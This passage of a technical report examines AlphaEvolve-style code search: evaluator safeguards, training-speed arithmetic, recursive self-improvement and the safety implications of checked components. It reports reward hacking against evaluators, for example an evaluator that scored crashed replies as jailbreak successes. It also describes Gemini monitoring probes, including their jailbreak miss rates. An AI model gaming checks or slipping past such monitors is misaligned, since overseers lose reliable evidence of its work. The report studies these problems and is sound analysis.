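3. Use exact arithmetic where the problem allows it, so that there is no tolerance to exploit.
4. Keep some data out of the search and use them only on the finalists.
5. Ask someone else to write a second evaluator from the specification, without seeing the first one.
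6. Read the winning program if it is short enough.
7. Release the component in stages, with the old version ready to return, and measure the result that users care about.

The first three can run automatically on thousands of candidates. The others take more time or need people, so they suit a few finalists.

A hidden test that rejects candidates during the search is not held-out data, because its results affect which programs survive, and the search can gradually fit it. Pelleriti and colleagues were able to detect overfitting because they kept the contests' private tests out of the search completely.

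A second evaluation can change which program ranks first. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its results with Sakana's archive on 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers first reviewed the archive's fastest supposedly correct kernel for signs of gaming and for code that only called PyTorch. If it failed, they reviewed the next fastest, and continued until they accepted one or had none left.

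Language models can help with such reviews, but they make too many mistakes to be relied on alone. Lange and colleagues tuned three of them to spot errors in compilation, memory access and numerical results, using 30 kernels for each. Their accuracy was 82%, 80% and 73%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Filtering candidates this way raised the share of valid forward-pass kernels from 55–70% to 80–85%, which saved GPU time. The kernels that passed the filter still went through the ordinary tests.

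Checking a program by reading it also has limits. In the study of mathematicians, some evolved programs had more than 1,000 lines, and participants mostly judged them by their outputs and pictures. For a program that will go into production, the engineer can score shorter versions higher so that a person can read the winning program.

### A strict evaluator for encryption kernels

Gorantala and colleagues used many of these safeguards when they evolved TPU kernels for computing on encrypted data. However, their first evaluator did not test every value in a lookup table with three one-bit inputs, which has only eight entries. They changed it to test all eight, and they describe such complete tests as essential for preventing reward hacking.

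The evaluator also tests parts of the calculation separately on random inputs. If a candidate changes the encryption settings, a separate tool checks that they still provide at least 128-bit security. Another test runs a long chain of operations, because some settings work for short calculations but make decryption fail after long ones.

Gorantala and colleagues worked on two encryption schemes, TFHE and CKKS, which are tested differently. The evaluator encrypts new random inputs for TFHE, but uses a hidden set of fixed inputs and expected outputs for CKKS. A search could in principle fit these fixed cases, so the evidence for CKKS is weaker.

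The choice of what to time also mattered. When the team evolved isolated operations, such as one multiplication step, the complete operation did not get faster. They then let AlphaEvolve change a larger part of the TFHE code and scored it on the complete operation. This cut the time from 10 to 5.6 milliseconds, and further changes cut it to 4 milliseconds.

The searches ran on 100 TPU v5e chips, and the team reports these gains within 24 hours:

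| Operation | Before (ms) | After (ms) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFHE bootstrap | 10 | 4 | 2.5× |
| CKKS rotation | 4.85 | 3.71 | 1.31× |
| CKKS multiplication | 6.34 | 5.36 | 1.18× |

Gorantala and colleagues also report a 2.85-times speedup for the main step inside the TFHE operation, but the times they list, 9.4 and 3.5 milliseconds, give a speedup of about 2.7 times. This discrepancy does not affect the table. The paper links to the TFHE code changes in Google's public Jaxite library, so outsiders can read the code and, if they have access to a TPU, time it themselves.

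### How Google's infrastructure results compare

Novikov and colleagues report some of the same safeguards for the components of Google's own infrastructure, but give much less detail.

| Component | Reported checks | Details not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Tile-size heuristic | Timing on real TPUs, held-out shapes, use in production | The rule's code, timing method and results by shape |
| Job-scheduling heuristic | Simulation, more recent workloads, measurement across the fleet | The simulator and how it scored candidates |
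| Attention kernel | Original code as the reference, random inputs, expert confirmation | Tolerance, range of inputs and the experts' method |
| TPU circuit | Verification and validation by TPU designers | Verification method and the area or power saved |

The scheduling rule has the strongest evidence, because the fleet measurements confirmed the simulator's results.

Testing the tile-size heuristic on held-out shapes would not reveal an error in the timing code if Google used the same code in the search. The reported 1% reduction in Gemini's training time is a better check on the timing, because a kernel that only appeared faster would not shorten a training run.

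The attention kernel has no such check, because Novikov and colleagues report no deployment.

Google has not published the evaluators for these four components, and Novikov and colleagues do not say how many high-scoring candidates failed a later check. That number would help outsiders judge the evaluators. If experts had rejected many candidates that passed the automatic tests, the final result would depend heavily on the experts' review.

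## Measuring how much faster the next model is trained

AlphaEvolve's tile-size heuristic made a Gemini kernel 23% faster on average but shortened Gemini's training by only 1%, because the kernel takes up a small part of the run. An engineer can use these two figures to estimate the kernel's share of training time and how much more time could be saved by speeding it up further.

### From one kernel to the whole run

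A kernel that runs 23% faster does the same work in 1/1.23 = 81.3% of the time, so its running time falls by 18.7%. If that cut the whole run by 1%, the kernel's share of training time must have been

```
0.01 / 0.187 = 0.053
```

or about 5.3%. Some people write "23% faster" when they mean 23% less time, and the share would then be about 4.3%. Either way, a kernel that took no time at all would shorten training by only about 5%.

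Rounding adds more uncertainty than the wording does. Any saving between 0.5% and 1.5% rounds to 1%, so the share could be from 2.7% to 8%.

The general rule is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a component takes up a share f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then

```
new total time / old total time = (1 − f) + f/s
```

The first term is the time for everything else, which stays the same. However large s becomes, the total cannot fall below 1 − f. For a kernel with a 5.3% share, the rule gives these savings:

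| Speed of the kernel | Reduction in total training time |
|---|---|
| 1.23 times as fast | 1.0% |
| 2 times as fast | 2.7% |
| 10 times as fast | 4.8% |
| Takes no time | 5.3% |

Speeding up the same kernel again also saves less each time. After the first improvement, the kernel's share of training time falls to 4.4%, so another 23% speedup would cut training time by only 0.8%. Engineers can avoid this by working on other components, but they would need 69 successive cuts of 1% to halve the training time.

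### Checking the 1%

Novikov and colleagues call the 1% a "corresponding" reduction in overall training time. They do not say whether Google timed real training runs or calculated the figure from the kernel's share of training time. A calculated figure would not confirm the kernel timings, because it would be based on them. They also do not say which Gemini model the figure refers to, or whether "overall" includes the smaller experiments that come before the main run.

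Amdahl's law in this form assumes that a program does one thing at a time, but accelerators often calculate while they exchange data with other chips. If a chip finishes a multiplication early and then has to wait for data, the faster kernel saves no time. The kernel may therefore have been running for more than 5.3% of the time, with part of its speedup lost to waiting.

An engineer can measure the saving directly by timing complete training steps with the old rule and the new one. Suppose the time per step has a standard deviation of 2%. Averages over 100 steps with each rule would typically differ by about 0.3% by chance, so a 1% gain would be detectable. Machines can also slow down for minutes at a time, so alternating between the two rules in short blocks is better than running all the steps with one rule first.

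The search also used computing time, but Novikov and colleagues do not report how much. At the upper limits described earlier, a search could take 300,000 compute-hours. If those were accelerator hours, a 1% saving would offset them only over training runs totaling 30 million hours. A kernel timing usually takes far less than 100 hours, so this search probably used much less.

### How many days of progress 1% is worth

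Training also becomes more efficient because researchers find better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of this algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls. If efficiency triples in a year, training that took three months can be done in one month on the same chips, with the same resulting capability.

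At a steady rate of improvement, a 1% saving is worth

```
365 × ln(1/0.99) / ln(yearly improvement)
```

days of progress. The table applies this formula to the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text.

| Estimated improvement per year | What it covers | Days of progress equal to a 1% saving |
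|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Pretraining of small models | 9.0 |
| 2.5× | Pretraining of the largest models | 4.0 |
| 3× | Pretraining | 3.3 |
| 3.5× | All of training | 2.9 |
| 10× | All of training | 1.6 |

At a sixfold rate, the answer would be about two days. The estimates vary so much partly because companies have released little information about the computing used for models since 2024 and partly because some methods help large models more than small ones.

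Most of these estimates concern the amount of computing, whereas a faster kernel does the same computing in less time. One figure in the paper is more comparable because it measures time. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the time needed to match the performance of GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700. That is a factor of about 2.5 a year, and at that rate a 1% cut in training time equals about four days of progress.

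A few days of progress can still be worth a lot of money. A 1% saving on a $100 million training run would be $1 million, and Google can use the same heuristic on later runs.

### Why the scheduling gain can't be added

The kernel's 1% is a share of Gemini's training time, while the scheduling rule's 0.7% is a share of Google's general computing capacity, so the two figures cannot be added. Spare processor cores don't speed up a training run delayed by a shortage of TPUs, though they could help if the delay is in preparing the training text.

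The 0.7% also does not build up from year to year. Novikov and colleagues said in May 2025 that the rule had been in production for over a year. In its second year it still recovered the same 0.7%, which is useful but does not make Google's computing capacity grow any faster.

### Engineers' time

Novikov and colleagues write in the AlphaEvolve paper that days of automated search replaced several months of engineering work, but their launch announcement says it replaced only weeks. A three-day search would be about 30 times faster than three months of work and 7 times faster than three weeks. Neither account says whether the days include writing and testing the evaluator, which can take longer than the search.

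The time engineers save may matter more than the 1%, since they can spend it on the other 95% of the training run. They can also tune kernels that nobody would have had time for. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper on a similar system at Meta, reports that an expert needs two to eight weeks to tune one kernel for one type of chip. Meta has thousands of such combinations, and a new generation of chips arrives every 12 to 18 months. Tuning 1,000 combinations by hand would take one person roughly 40 to 150 years.

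Faster tuning also lets Google use each improvement sooner. But if a new kernel gives a 1% gain, having it three months sooner adds little, so most of the value has to come from tuning more components.

### What Google and other companies report

Novikov and colleagues (2025) describe moderate gains and a feedback loop that takes months. As a rough estimate, if each round took three months and cut training time by another 1%, training would take about 4% less time after a year. By comparison, tripling algorithmic efficiency cuts the computing needed by 67%.

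The AlphaEvolve paper also suggests that Google could train the next Gemini models on what AlphaEvolve finds, so that they can produce similar results without a long search. This would improve the models themselves, while a faster kernel only shortens their training.

By May 2026, Novikov and colleagues were calling AlphaEvolve "a core component of our infrastructure" and said it had moved beyond pilot testing. They reported that it found cache policies in two days, work that had previously taken people months. These reports are evidence of wider use, but without a new figure for Gemini's training time, they don't show whether AlphaEvolve's effect on training speed has grown.

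Some of Google's customers report gains much larger than 1%. The software company Schrödinger made both training and using its models of forces between atoms about four times as fast, and Klarna doubled its training speed. Gemini's gain was probably smaller because its engineers had left less room for improvement.

Meta (2026) reports that its system, KernelEvolve, increased training throughput by over 25% for an advertising model on MTIA, Meta's own AI chip. At 25% higher throughput, training on the same data takes 20% less time. By Amdahl's law, the parts that KernelEvolve sped up must have taken at least 20% of the original training time. Meta also reports that KernelEvolve increased inference throughput by over 60% for another advertising model on NVIDIA chips and reduced weeks of engineering work to hours.

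An advertising model can't write kernels, so these gains don't create the same loop as Gemini's kernel. KernelEvolve's feedback comes from its own search records. It stores successful methods for later searches, and Meta trains smaller language models on the records to write kernels. Meta describes the effect as compounding but publishes no results showing that each round needs less work than the last.

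*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, describes a test that the company repeats with every new model. Anthropic gives Claude code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

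To make the program run 52 times as fast, Claude must have improved code that accounted for at least 98% of the original running time. Code that experts have tuned for years has no such easy gains left. The test therefore shows that Claude has become much better at optimizing code, but not that Anthropic trains its large models 52 times as fast.

Anthropic also polled 130 research employees in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, though the company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

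All the figures in this table are self-reported.

| Company | Figure | What it refers to | Reported effect on training a later language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1% less time | Gemini's training | Direct |
| Google | 0.7% of resources recovered | General computing fleet | None |
| Meta | Over 25% higher throughput | Training one advertising model | None |
| Anthropic | About 52 times as fast | Training a small test model | None |
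| Anthropic | About 4 times the output | Employees' estimates of their own work | None given as a number |

Some company figures measure only how much their staff use AI. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The growth shows that OpenAI thinks this work is worth paying for, but it doesn't show how much sooner its next model will be ready.

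### When one gain leads to the next

Suppose one round of improvement cuts training time by 1%, and each later round saves half as much as the one before. The savings are then 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and they never total more than 2%. The total grows steadily only if each round saves as much as the last, and its growth accelerates only if each round saves more.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) turns this idea into a test called recursive gain. A system passes if it helps produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger improvement with the same resources. The gains count as recursive self-improvement only if they also continue over a sequence of successors.

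Training the same Gemini model in 1% less time does not make it better at finding kernels. The model becomes slightly better only if Google uses the saved time to train it further or to run more experiments. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point, that changing one component does not necessarily improve a system's general research ability.

Easy gains also run out. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel already running at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed. In the earlier example of tiled multiplication, the kernel with large tiles reached 78.5% of the chip's peak speed, so further tuning could make it at most 1.27 times as fast.

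Amdahl's law applies to research as well as to computing, so as some steps speed up, the remaining ones take up more of the total time. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "growth spurt" for progress that accelerates because AI improves one part of the process, then slows when another part holds it back. That other part can be human work. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than its engineers can check it. Among the components in this report, more kernels would then be waiting for the kind of expert confirmation that the attention kernel received.

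### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues try to put a number on the whole loop. They ask when better AI would be enough to accelerate progress without any growth in the number of researchers or the amount of computing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Their calculation has three steps:

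1. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that 1% more effort eventually gives 1% more efficiency.
2. In past data, 1% more efficiency corresponds to about 0.065 more points on the index.
3. To keep the loop going, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least 1%, which works out at about 15% per point.

They then estimate the actual effect from Anthropic's figures. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI coding tools had little proven benefit. If researchers became four times as productive over those 16 points, the gain was about 9% per point. To gain 15% per point, they would have had to become about ten times as productive.

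At 9% more research effort per point of capability, a 1% gain in efficiency raises research effort by only about 0.6%, so the loop weakens with each cycle. If Google used all the time saved by the Gemini kernel for more training, the extra capability would be worth about 0.065 points, compared with the one-point difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

The 9% is a rough estimate because it relies on employees' estimates of their own productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues think are very likely too high. Those estimates are also for Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. If the true gain in productivity was smaller, the 9% overstates the strength of the loop. But the 9% is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect per point has been rising, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold.

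A July 2026 note by two of the paper's authors (METR, 2026) calls the calibration "very loose". They do not find the evidence for any possible bottleneck overwhelming and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Computing power could be the hardest bottleneck to remove. Researchers need chips to test new ideas, however quickly AI proposes them, and some improved methods help only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite work suggesting that AI systems may soon run out of improvements they can find by optimizing algorithms on their own.

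*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a loop through the economy, in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive in the model if the loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In one simulation, this happens within six years, and bottlenecks do not prevent it if automation advances quickly enough. But the simulation assumes that AI fully automates software research and does 5% of the research in other fields, which is far more than tuning kernels.

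Google could measure the part of the loop that runs through AlphaEvolve by giving each new Gemini model the same kernel to improve, starting from the best heuristic found so far, and recording the gain, the computing used and the hours people spent. Anthropic's test starts from the same slow code every time, so it does not show whether newer models can keep finding gains after older models have found the easy ones. Starting each test from Google's current best code would show this, as well as whether each gain took less work than the last.

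## Changes that can be judged only by training a model

Engineers can check a sorting routine's output against the definition of a sorted list, but they have no equivalent reference for a new language model. Developers train models because nobody can write down what the finished network should compute.

A change to how a model learns can be judged only by training a model with it and measuring the result. The change might be to the architecture, which is the arrangement of the network's layers, or to the optimizer, the rule that sets how far to adjust each parameter after each batch. It might also be to the training data or the reward signal used in reinforcement learning. Changing any of these produces a different model. Functional equivalence is the wrong test because the engineer wants the model to be different, as long as it is better.

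Engineers can still check that the code does what its author intended. For example, they can test whether a program follows the published formula for AdamW, a widely used optimizer, but this won't tell them whether AdamW will train a better model than Adam, the older optimizer it modifies.

AlphaEvolve can search for both kinds of change, because an evaluator can train a model and return its accuracy. The 2025 paper by Novikov and colleagues illustrates the system with an image classifier that is right 86.2% of the time. Gemini proposes increasing the number of main layer groups from three to six and switching from Adam to AdamW. The edit is explained with rules of thumb, such as that a larger network can learn more complex features. The illustration gives no score for the new version. If the score were higher, an engineer would still have to train a model with each change alone to find out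 which had helped.

### How many runs a small gain needs

Two training runs with the same settings usually produce different models, because each starts from different random parameters and may process its data in a different order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so a useless change can look like an improvement if it is tested with a seed that happens to produce a better model.

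Here is an example with invented numbers. A new optimizer lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by 0.3%. The losses of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.4%. If the engineer trains n models with each optimizer, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

```
0.4% × √(2/n)
```

With one run of each optimizer, the standard error of the difference is 0.57%, nearly twice the gain, so the better optimizer will look worse about 30% of the time. The table shows how more runs help. A gain counts as detected if the difference is more than 1.96 standard errors, which happens by chance in 5% of comparisons between equally good optimizers.

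| Runs with each optimizer | Standard error | Chance that a useless change looks at least 0.3% better | Chance of detecting a real 0.3% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57% | 30% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 12% | 22% |
| 14 | 0.15% | 2% | 51% |
| 28 | 0.11% | 0.3% | 80% |

An engineer who wants an 80% chance of detecting the gain therefore needs 28 runs with each optimizer, or 56 in total. A gain of 0.15% would need four times as many. Using the same seeds and data order for both optimizers can reduce the number of runs needed. If the paired results had a correlation of 0.5, 14 pairs of runs would be enough.

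No developer can train a large language model 56 times to test one small change, so developers have to test it on small models. Even if a search uses 100 compute-hours on each candidate, about the most that Novikov and colleagues suggest, each of 28 training runs can get only about three and a half compute-hours.

As with noisy timings, a search tends to pick lucky results. With the variation in this example, the luckiest of 1,000 useless changes would look about 1.3% better than average, more than four times the real gain. The engineer can retrain the best-scoring changes with new seeds, and should compare only the new scores because the original ones were selected partly by luck.

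### When the small trial picks the wrong winner

In Google DeepMind's 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues list neural network building blocks, synthetic data and safety mitigations for frontier models among AlphaEvolve's uses. They do not name the papers behind these uses, but they thank researchers who wrote papers on all three, so those are probably the relevant papers.

The building blocks are activation functions, which a network applies to the numbers passing between its layers. Without them, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. The standard choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

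In *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions* (2026), Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues started AlphaEvolve from ReLU. For each candidate activation function, the evaluator trained small networks to imitate mathematical functions, such as polynomials and waves, and tested them outside the range of their training data. For example, a network might train on inputs between 0 and 0.5 and be tested on inputs between 0.5 and 1. The team also limited how much arithmetic a candidate could use, a limit an engineer can check without training anything.

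They then put the best candidates into established networks and trained the networks from scratch on standard datasets of images, molecules and step-by-step algorithms. The table compares three of the evolved functions with two common ones, ReLU and GELU.

| Activation function | Error in the small trial (thousandths) | Result on the standard datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Turbulent (evolved) | 29.8 | Failed to carry over |
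| GELUSine (evolved) | 54.7 | Better than ReLU |
| GELU-Sinc (evolved) | 68.7 | Best overall |
| GELU | 78.8 | Better than ReLU |
| ReLU | 93.1 | Baseline |

An engineer who trusted the small trial would have chosen the turbulent function, which has less than half the error of GELU-Sinc there. Its output depends on the average and spread of all the numbers in a batch, and it had fitted itself to the patterns of the synthetic data. GELU-Sinc treats each number separately:

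```
GELU(x) × (1 + sin(πx) / (2πx))
```

Longer searches made overfitting worse. AlphaEvolve first rediscovered known functions, then found useful combinations of them, and finally produced elaborate functions that scored very well on the small trial but overfitted it. The best time to stop the search was therefore before it reached its highest score.

Retraining on standard datasets revealed the failure, but none of those four datasets tests a language model, so a developer would have to check GELU-Sinc again before using it in one. *Evolutionary Optimization of Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2020) also found that evolved functions worked best on the architecture and dataset used to find them.

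### An exact score can still mislead

An experiment with no random variation shows that randomness is only part of the difficulty. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used AlphaEvolve to improve the rules by which programs learn games with hidden information, such as poker. They scored each rule by exploitability, the average amount a player could gain by switching to the best possible response. Exploitability is zero when no player can gain by switching. The games were small enough for a computer to calculate it exactly, and the learning rules used no random numbers.

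The task is partly specified, because the final strategy should have an exploitability of zero. But Li and colleagues have no proof that their rules always reach zero, so they had to compare the rules by running them.

The search used four games, and the researchers tested the result on 14 others. Compared with human-designed rules, one evolved rule had the lowest exploitability on 15 of the 18 games. The researchers then removed its parts one at a time. Without the part that tracks how much the results fluctuate, exploitability was typically about seven times as high on the four search games but only about 7% higher on the others.

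A simplified version with three main parts did much worse than the original on the search games, but its exploitability on the other games was typically about 24% lower. One part leaves the first 500 rounds out of the final average. This suits the 1,000-round tests, but a run of fewer than 500 rounds would end before averaging began.

People had to decide which parts to keep. All these results also come from a single search, and many of the test games are larger versions of the games used in the search.

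### Probes that monitor Gemini

The safety mitigations are probably probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal numbers while it processes a prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that check prompts for requests to help with cyberattacks. Running these probes takes far less computation than having a second language model read every prompt.

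AlphaEvolve started from an attention probe, a design that gives some parts of the prompt more weight than others. It tried about 2,500 designs and closed about half the gap in test error between that probe and the best possible one. None of the test prompts had been used in training or in the search, and they were also of a different kind.

Because probes are small, the team could train each of the main designs with 100 seeds and keep the seed that did best on a validation set, a separate set of prompts for making such choices. This lowered the test error by a median of 0.3 percentage points compared with a typical seed. Changing the design lowered the error more, from 6.4% for the simplest probe to 2.5% for the best design, both with typical seeds.

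Kramár and colleagues believe that much of the large early improvement came from lucky seeds, and they reduced this effect by having the evaluator train each design several times. In their final comparison, they repeatedly resampled the results of the 100 seeds. The evolved probe beat the attention probe in more than 96% of the resamples, but it beat the best-supported human design in only about half.

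The overall error also hides large differences between types of prompt. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get past a model's safeguards.

| Type of error | Attention probe | Evolved probe |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 87.9% | 4.8% |
| Missed known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 11.3% |
| Missed newly generated jailbreaks | 43.4% | 27.6% |
| False alarms on short, ordinary prompts | 0.3% | 0.1% |
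| False alarms on very long, ordinary prompts | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Weighted overall error | 3.5% | 2.5% |

The evolved probe is much better at finding attacks in long prompts but misses more than four times as many known jailbreaks. The search's score left out jailbreaks and false alarms on long prompts, so those results could get worse without lowering the score. A benchmark for a language model has the same limitation and covers a smaller share of what the model can do.

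The overall error also depends on a choice of weights. Kramár and colleagues count a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. A company with other priorities could reasonably prefer a different probe.

The team also used AlphaEvolve to improve a prompt that generates jailbreaks for testing. Some candidate prompts produced jailbreaks so long that they crashed the servers running the model, and the evaluator counted the missing replies as successes. The team changed the evaluator to count missing replies as failures.

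Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the probes Google has deployed with Gemini, but they do not say that Google deployed the evolved design.

### More varied data

The "synthetic data" entry in Google DeepMind's list may refer to *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026). The researchers evolved a program that turns a short description, such as customers of food delivery apps in London, into a group of invented people. For each candidate program, a language model answered questionnaires as 25 such people, and the evaluator scored the answers on six measures of variety.

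On ten held-out questionnaires, the best program scored 0.82 for coverage of the range of possible views, compared with 0.73 for people sampled from a dataset based on US population statistics. Language models wrote both the questionnaires and the answers, so the measured variety depends partly on how a model portrays people.

Paglieri and colleagues intend the invented people for social simulations and for testing AI products, and they score the data on its variety. An engineer who wanted to use the same data for training would still have to train one model with it and one without, because variety can help a model or fill its training data with unrealistic examples.

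### What companies report

Klarna says that using AlphaEvolve improved a model's quality and doubled its training speed. In a statement published by Google Cloud, its engineers describe "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried". This is a customer's claim, and the statement does not specify how Klarna measured quality, how large the improvement was or how many seeds it tried.

InfoQ adds that Klarna kept the bit-exact reproducibility that financial regulation requires. This normally means that repeating a run with the same program, data and seed produces exactly the same model. Reproducibility makes the result easier to audit, but a different seed could still produce a better or worse model.

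Google is also automating such experiments for Gemini. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini* (2026) reports Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu as saying that in parts of the research, AI agents now test hypotheses, train test models and evaluate the results. The agents directly control some of the computing power set aside for Gemini. In a November 2026 interview, Kavukcuoglu attributed recent progress partly to AI's role in improving AI but gave no figure for its effect, according to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026). Agents that run more trials will also find more lucky seeds, so the number of experiments is a poor guide to how many of their findings are real.

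### Changes with only a partial reference

Some changes can be checked against a reference result, but there is no clear limit on how far the new result may differ from it. For example, an engineer who switches a multiplication from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can measure the error against the 16-bit result in minutes, but that measurement does not show how much error a training run can tolerate.

Training a model may also be the only way to judge an approximate kernel. Suppose an attention kernel saves time by skipping every position with a weight below 0.001. If 9,000 positions each have a weight of 0.0001, the kernel discards 90% of the total weight, and a comparison with the exact kernel would reveal this. If it discards only 1%, an engineer has to train a model to find out whether that matters, because the model might adapt to the missing information or might learn less from long texts.

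A short training run may also miss a problem. The biased rounding in low-precision attention, for instance, made the loss shoot up only after a period of normal training.

Training data can also be partly checked without training a model. *EvoSyn* (2025) evolves filters for synthetic problems whose solutions a computer can test, such as programming tasks. Tests can reject wrong solutions, but a model may learn very little from thousands of correct solutions to nearly identical problems.

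The table separates what an engineer can check first from what has to wait for training.

| Change | Check before training | Question that training has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit numbers | Size and bias of the errors | Does the model still learn as well? |
| Approximate attention | Difference from exact attention on saved data | Does the missing information matter? |
| New optimizer | Whether the code follows the formula | Does the formula train a better model? |
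| Synthetic programming problems | Whether each solution passes its tests | Does the collection teach the model anything useful? |
| New reward signal | Whether it scores known good and bad answers correctly | What else does the model learn to do to raise its score? |

The checks in the middle column take far less compute than a training run, so they are worth doing first. They also make a bad training result easier to interpret. If an engineer knows that an optimizer's code follows its formula and the model still trains badly, they can look for the problem in the formula or its settings.

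## What a checked component shows about the safety of the next model

If a new component gives exactly the same output as the old one and nothing else in the training run changes, the trained model is the same. The component therefore does not change the model's risks, and the tests used to check the component did not measure those risks.

### Why an exact replacement leaves the model unchanged

Each training step takes the current parameters and a batch of data, and returns new parameters. Call a step with the old component F and a step with the new one G:

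```
old run:   θ1 = F(θ0, batch 1)      θ2 = F(θ1, batch 2)      ...
new run:   φ1 = G(θ0, batch 1)      φ2 = G(φ1, batch 2)      ...
```

Both runs start from the same parameters, θ0, and use the same batches in the same order. If G always returns what F would, φ1 equals θ1. The second step then starts from identical parameters, so φ2 equals θ2, and the same holds for every later step. The finished models are therefore identical, and the runs differ only in time and cost.

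If the new run produces the same model as the old run would have, only a little sooner, that model will have the same faults. For example, if the old run's model would have refused 98% of requests for help with cyberattacks, or misled its testers, the new run's model will do the same.

An engineer can test whether a replacement component is exact by training for a few hundred steps with the original, then repeating the run with the replacement, using the same seed and deterministic settings. If any parameter differs at the end, the replacement is not exact.

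The argument compares the next model with a second version of it that will probably never be trained, because developers have little reason to train a large model twice. The previous model usually differs from the next one in data, size and training method, so its safety results don't carry over, however carefully engineers have checked the kernels.

### Which components meet the conditions

The table applies the argument to components covered earlier, assuming that a developer repeats a training run and changes only that component.

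| Component | Does it change any result? | Repeated run produces |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting routine, used on whole numbers | No | The same model |
| TPU circuit | No, if it is equivalent for every permitted input | The same model |
| Job-scheduling rule | No, but jobs may finish at different times | The same model, if the program fixes the order of data and sums |
| Tile-size heuristic | Yes, in the last digits | A slightly different model |
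| Attention kernel, if used in training | Probably, in the last digits | Probably a slightly different model |
| 48-multiplication algorithm | Yes, through different rounding | A different model |

The tile-size heuristic, the one result that Google credits with speeding up Gemini's training, does not meet the exact condition.

Even a component that meets its specification can change the model. Suppose a program sorts documents by length before training. A new sorting routine may reverse two documents of equal length. The result is still correctly sorted, but the model then trains on those documents in a different order.

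Small differences can also grow. For example, a hypothetical difference of one part in ten million that grows by 1% per step would reach 0.2% after 1,000 steps. In reinforcement learning, a slightly different probability can change one token of an answer and everything the model writes after it, so the next training step uses different text.

Even in these cases, if the rounding errors favor no direction, engineers have no reason to expect the new model to be more dangerous on average. Changing the tile size is then much like changing the random seed, and it yields one of the many models that the same recipe could have produced. But two such models can differ in rare behavior, so the company has to run its safety tests on the model it will release.

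### More training, and many changes at once

The exact replacement argument also assumes that the number of training steps stays the same. A developer who saves 1% of the time can finish early or use the saved time to run about 1% more steps, which the argument doesn't cover. Many training recipes also adjust the model by smaller amounts as the run nears its planned end, so a longer run differs from a shorter one well before the extra steps begin.

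One percent more training compute is unlikely to give a model a dangerous new ability. Larger savings, or many small ones together, can free enough compute to train a noticeably more capable model, which the developer has to assess as a new model.

Exact replacements combine safely if each is exact for every input it can receive from the others. Combining approximate replacements may be unsafe because their errors can add up. If 20 components can each shift a result by 0.01%, the combined shift can reach about 0.2%, or more if later steps amplify it. One component may also depend on an undocumented property of another. The encryption kernel, for example, works only while its inputs stay below 256.

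Twenty optional changes can be combined in more than a million ways, so engineers can't test every combination. They can train a small model with all the changes and another with none, and compare the results. If a single change causes a clear problem, they can find it in about five runs by switching off half of the remaining candidates each time. A problem that appears only when two changes are combined takes longer to find.

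None of this tests what the model does with its abilities. Novikov and colleagues write that automatic evaluation lets AlphaEvolve "avoid any incorrect suggestions from the base LLM", but it can catch only the mistakes the evaluator looks for. Their evaluators for Google's infrastructure measure properties such as speed, stranded capacity and agreement with a reference. A kernel that passes them would work equally well for training an honest model or a deceptive one.

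### Building AI from parts that people can check

Some researchers nevertheless see checkable parts as a way to make advanced AI safer. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argues that AI development consists of many bounded tasks, such as designing a network or testing a result, and that separate AI services could take them over. Better services would help people develop still better ones, so improvement could be recursive without a single agent that rewrites itself and pursues long-term goals.

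AlphaEvolve fits this account quite well. In Novikov and colleagues' diagram of the system, a human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?". The search has a limited budget and produces code that has no effect on training until somebody installs it. The Gemini model that proposes the code may have many other abilities, but the search uses only its ability to suggest edits.

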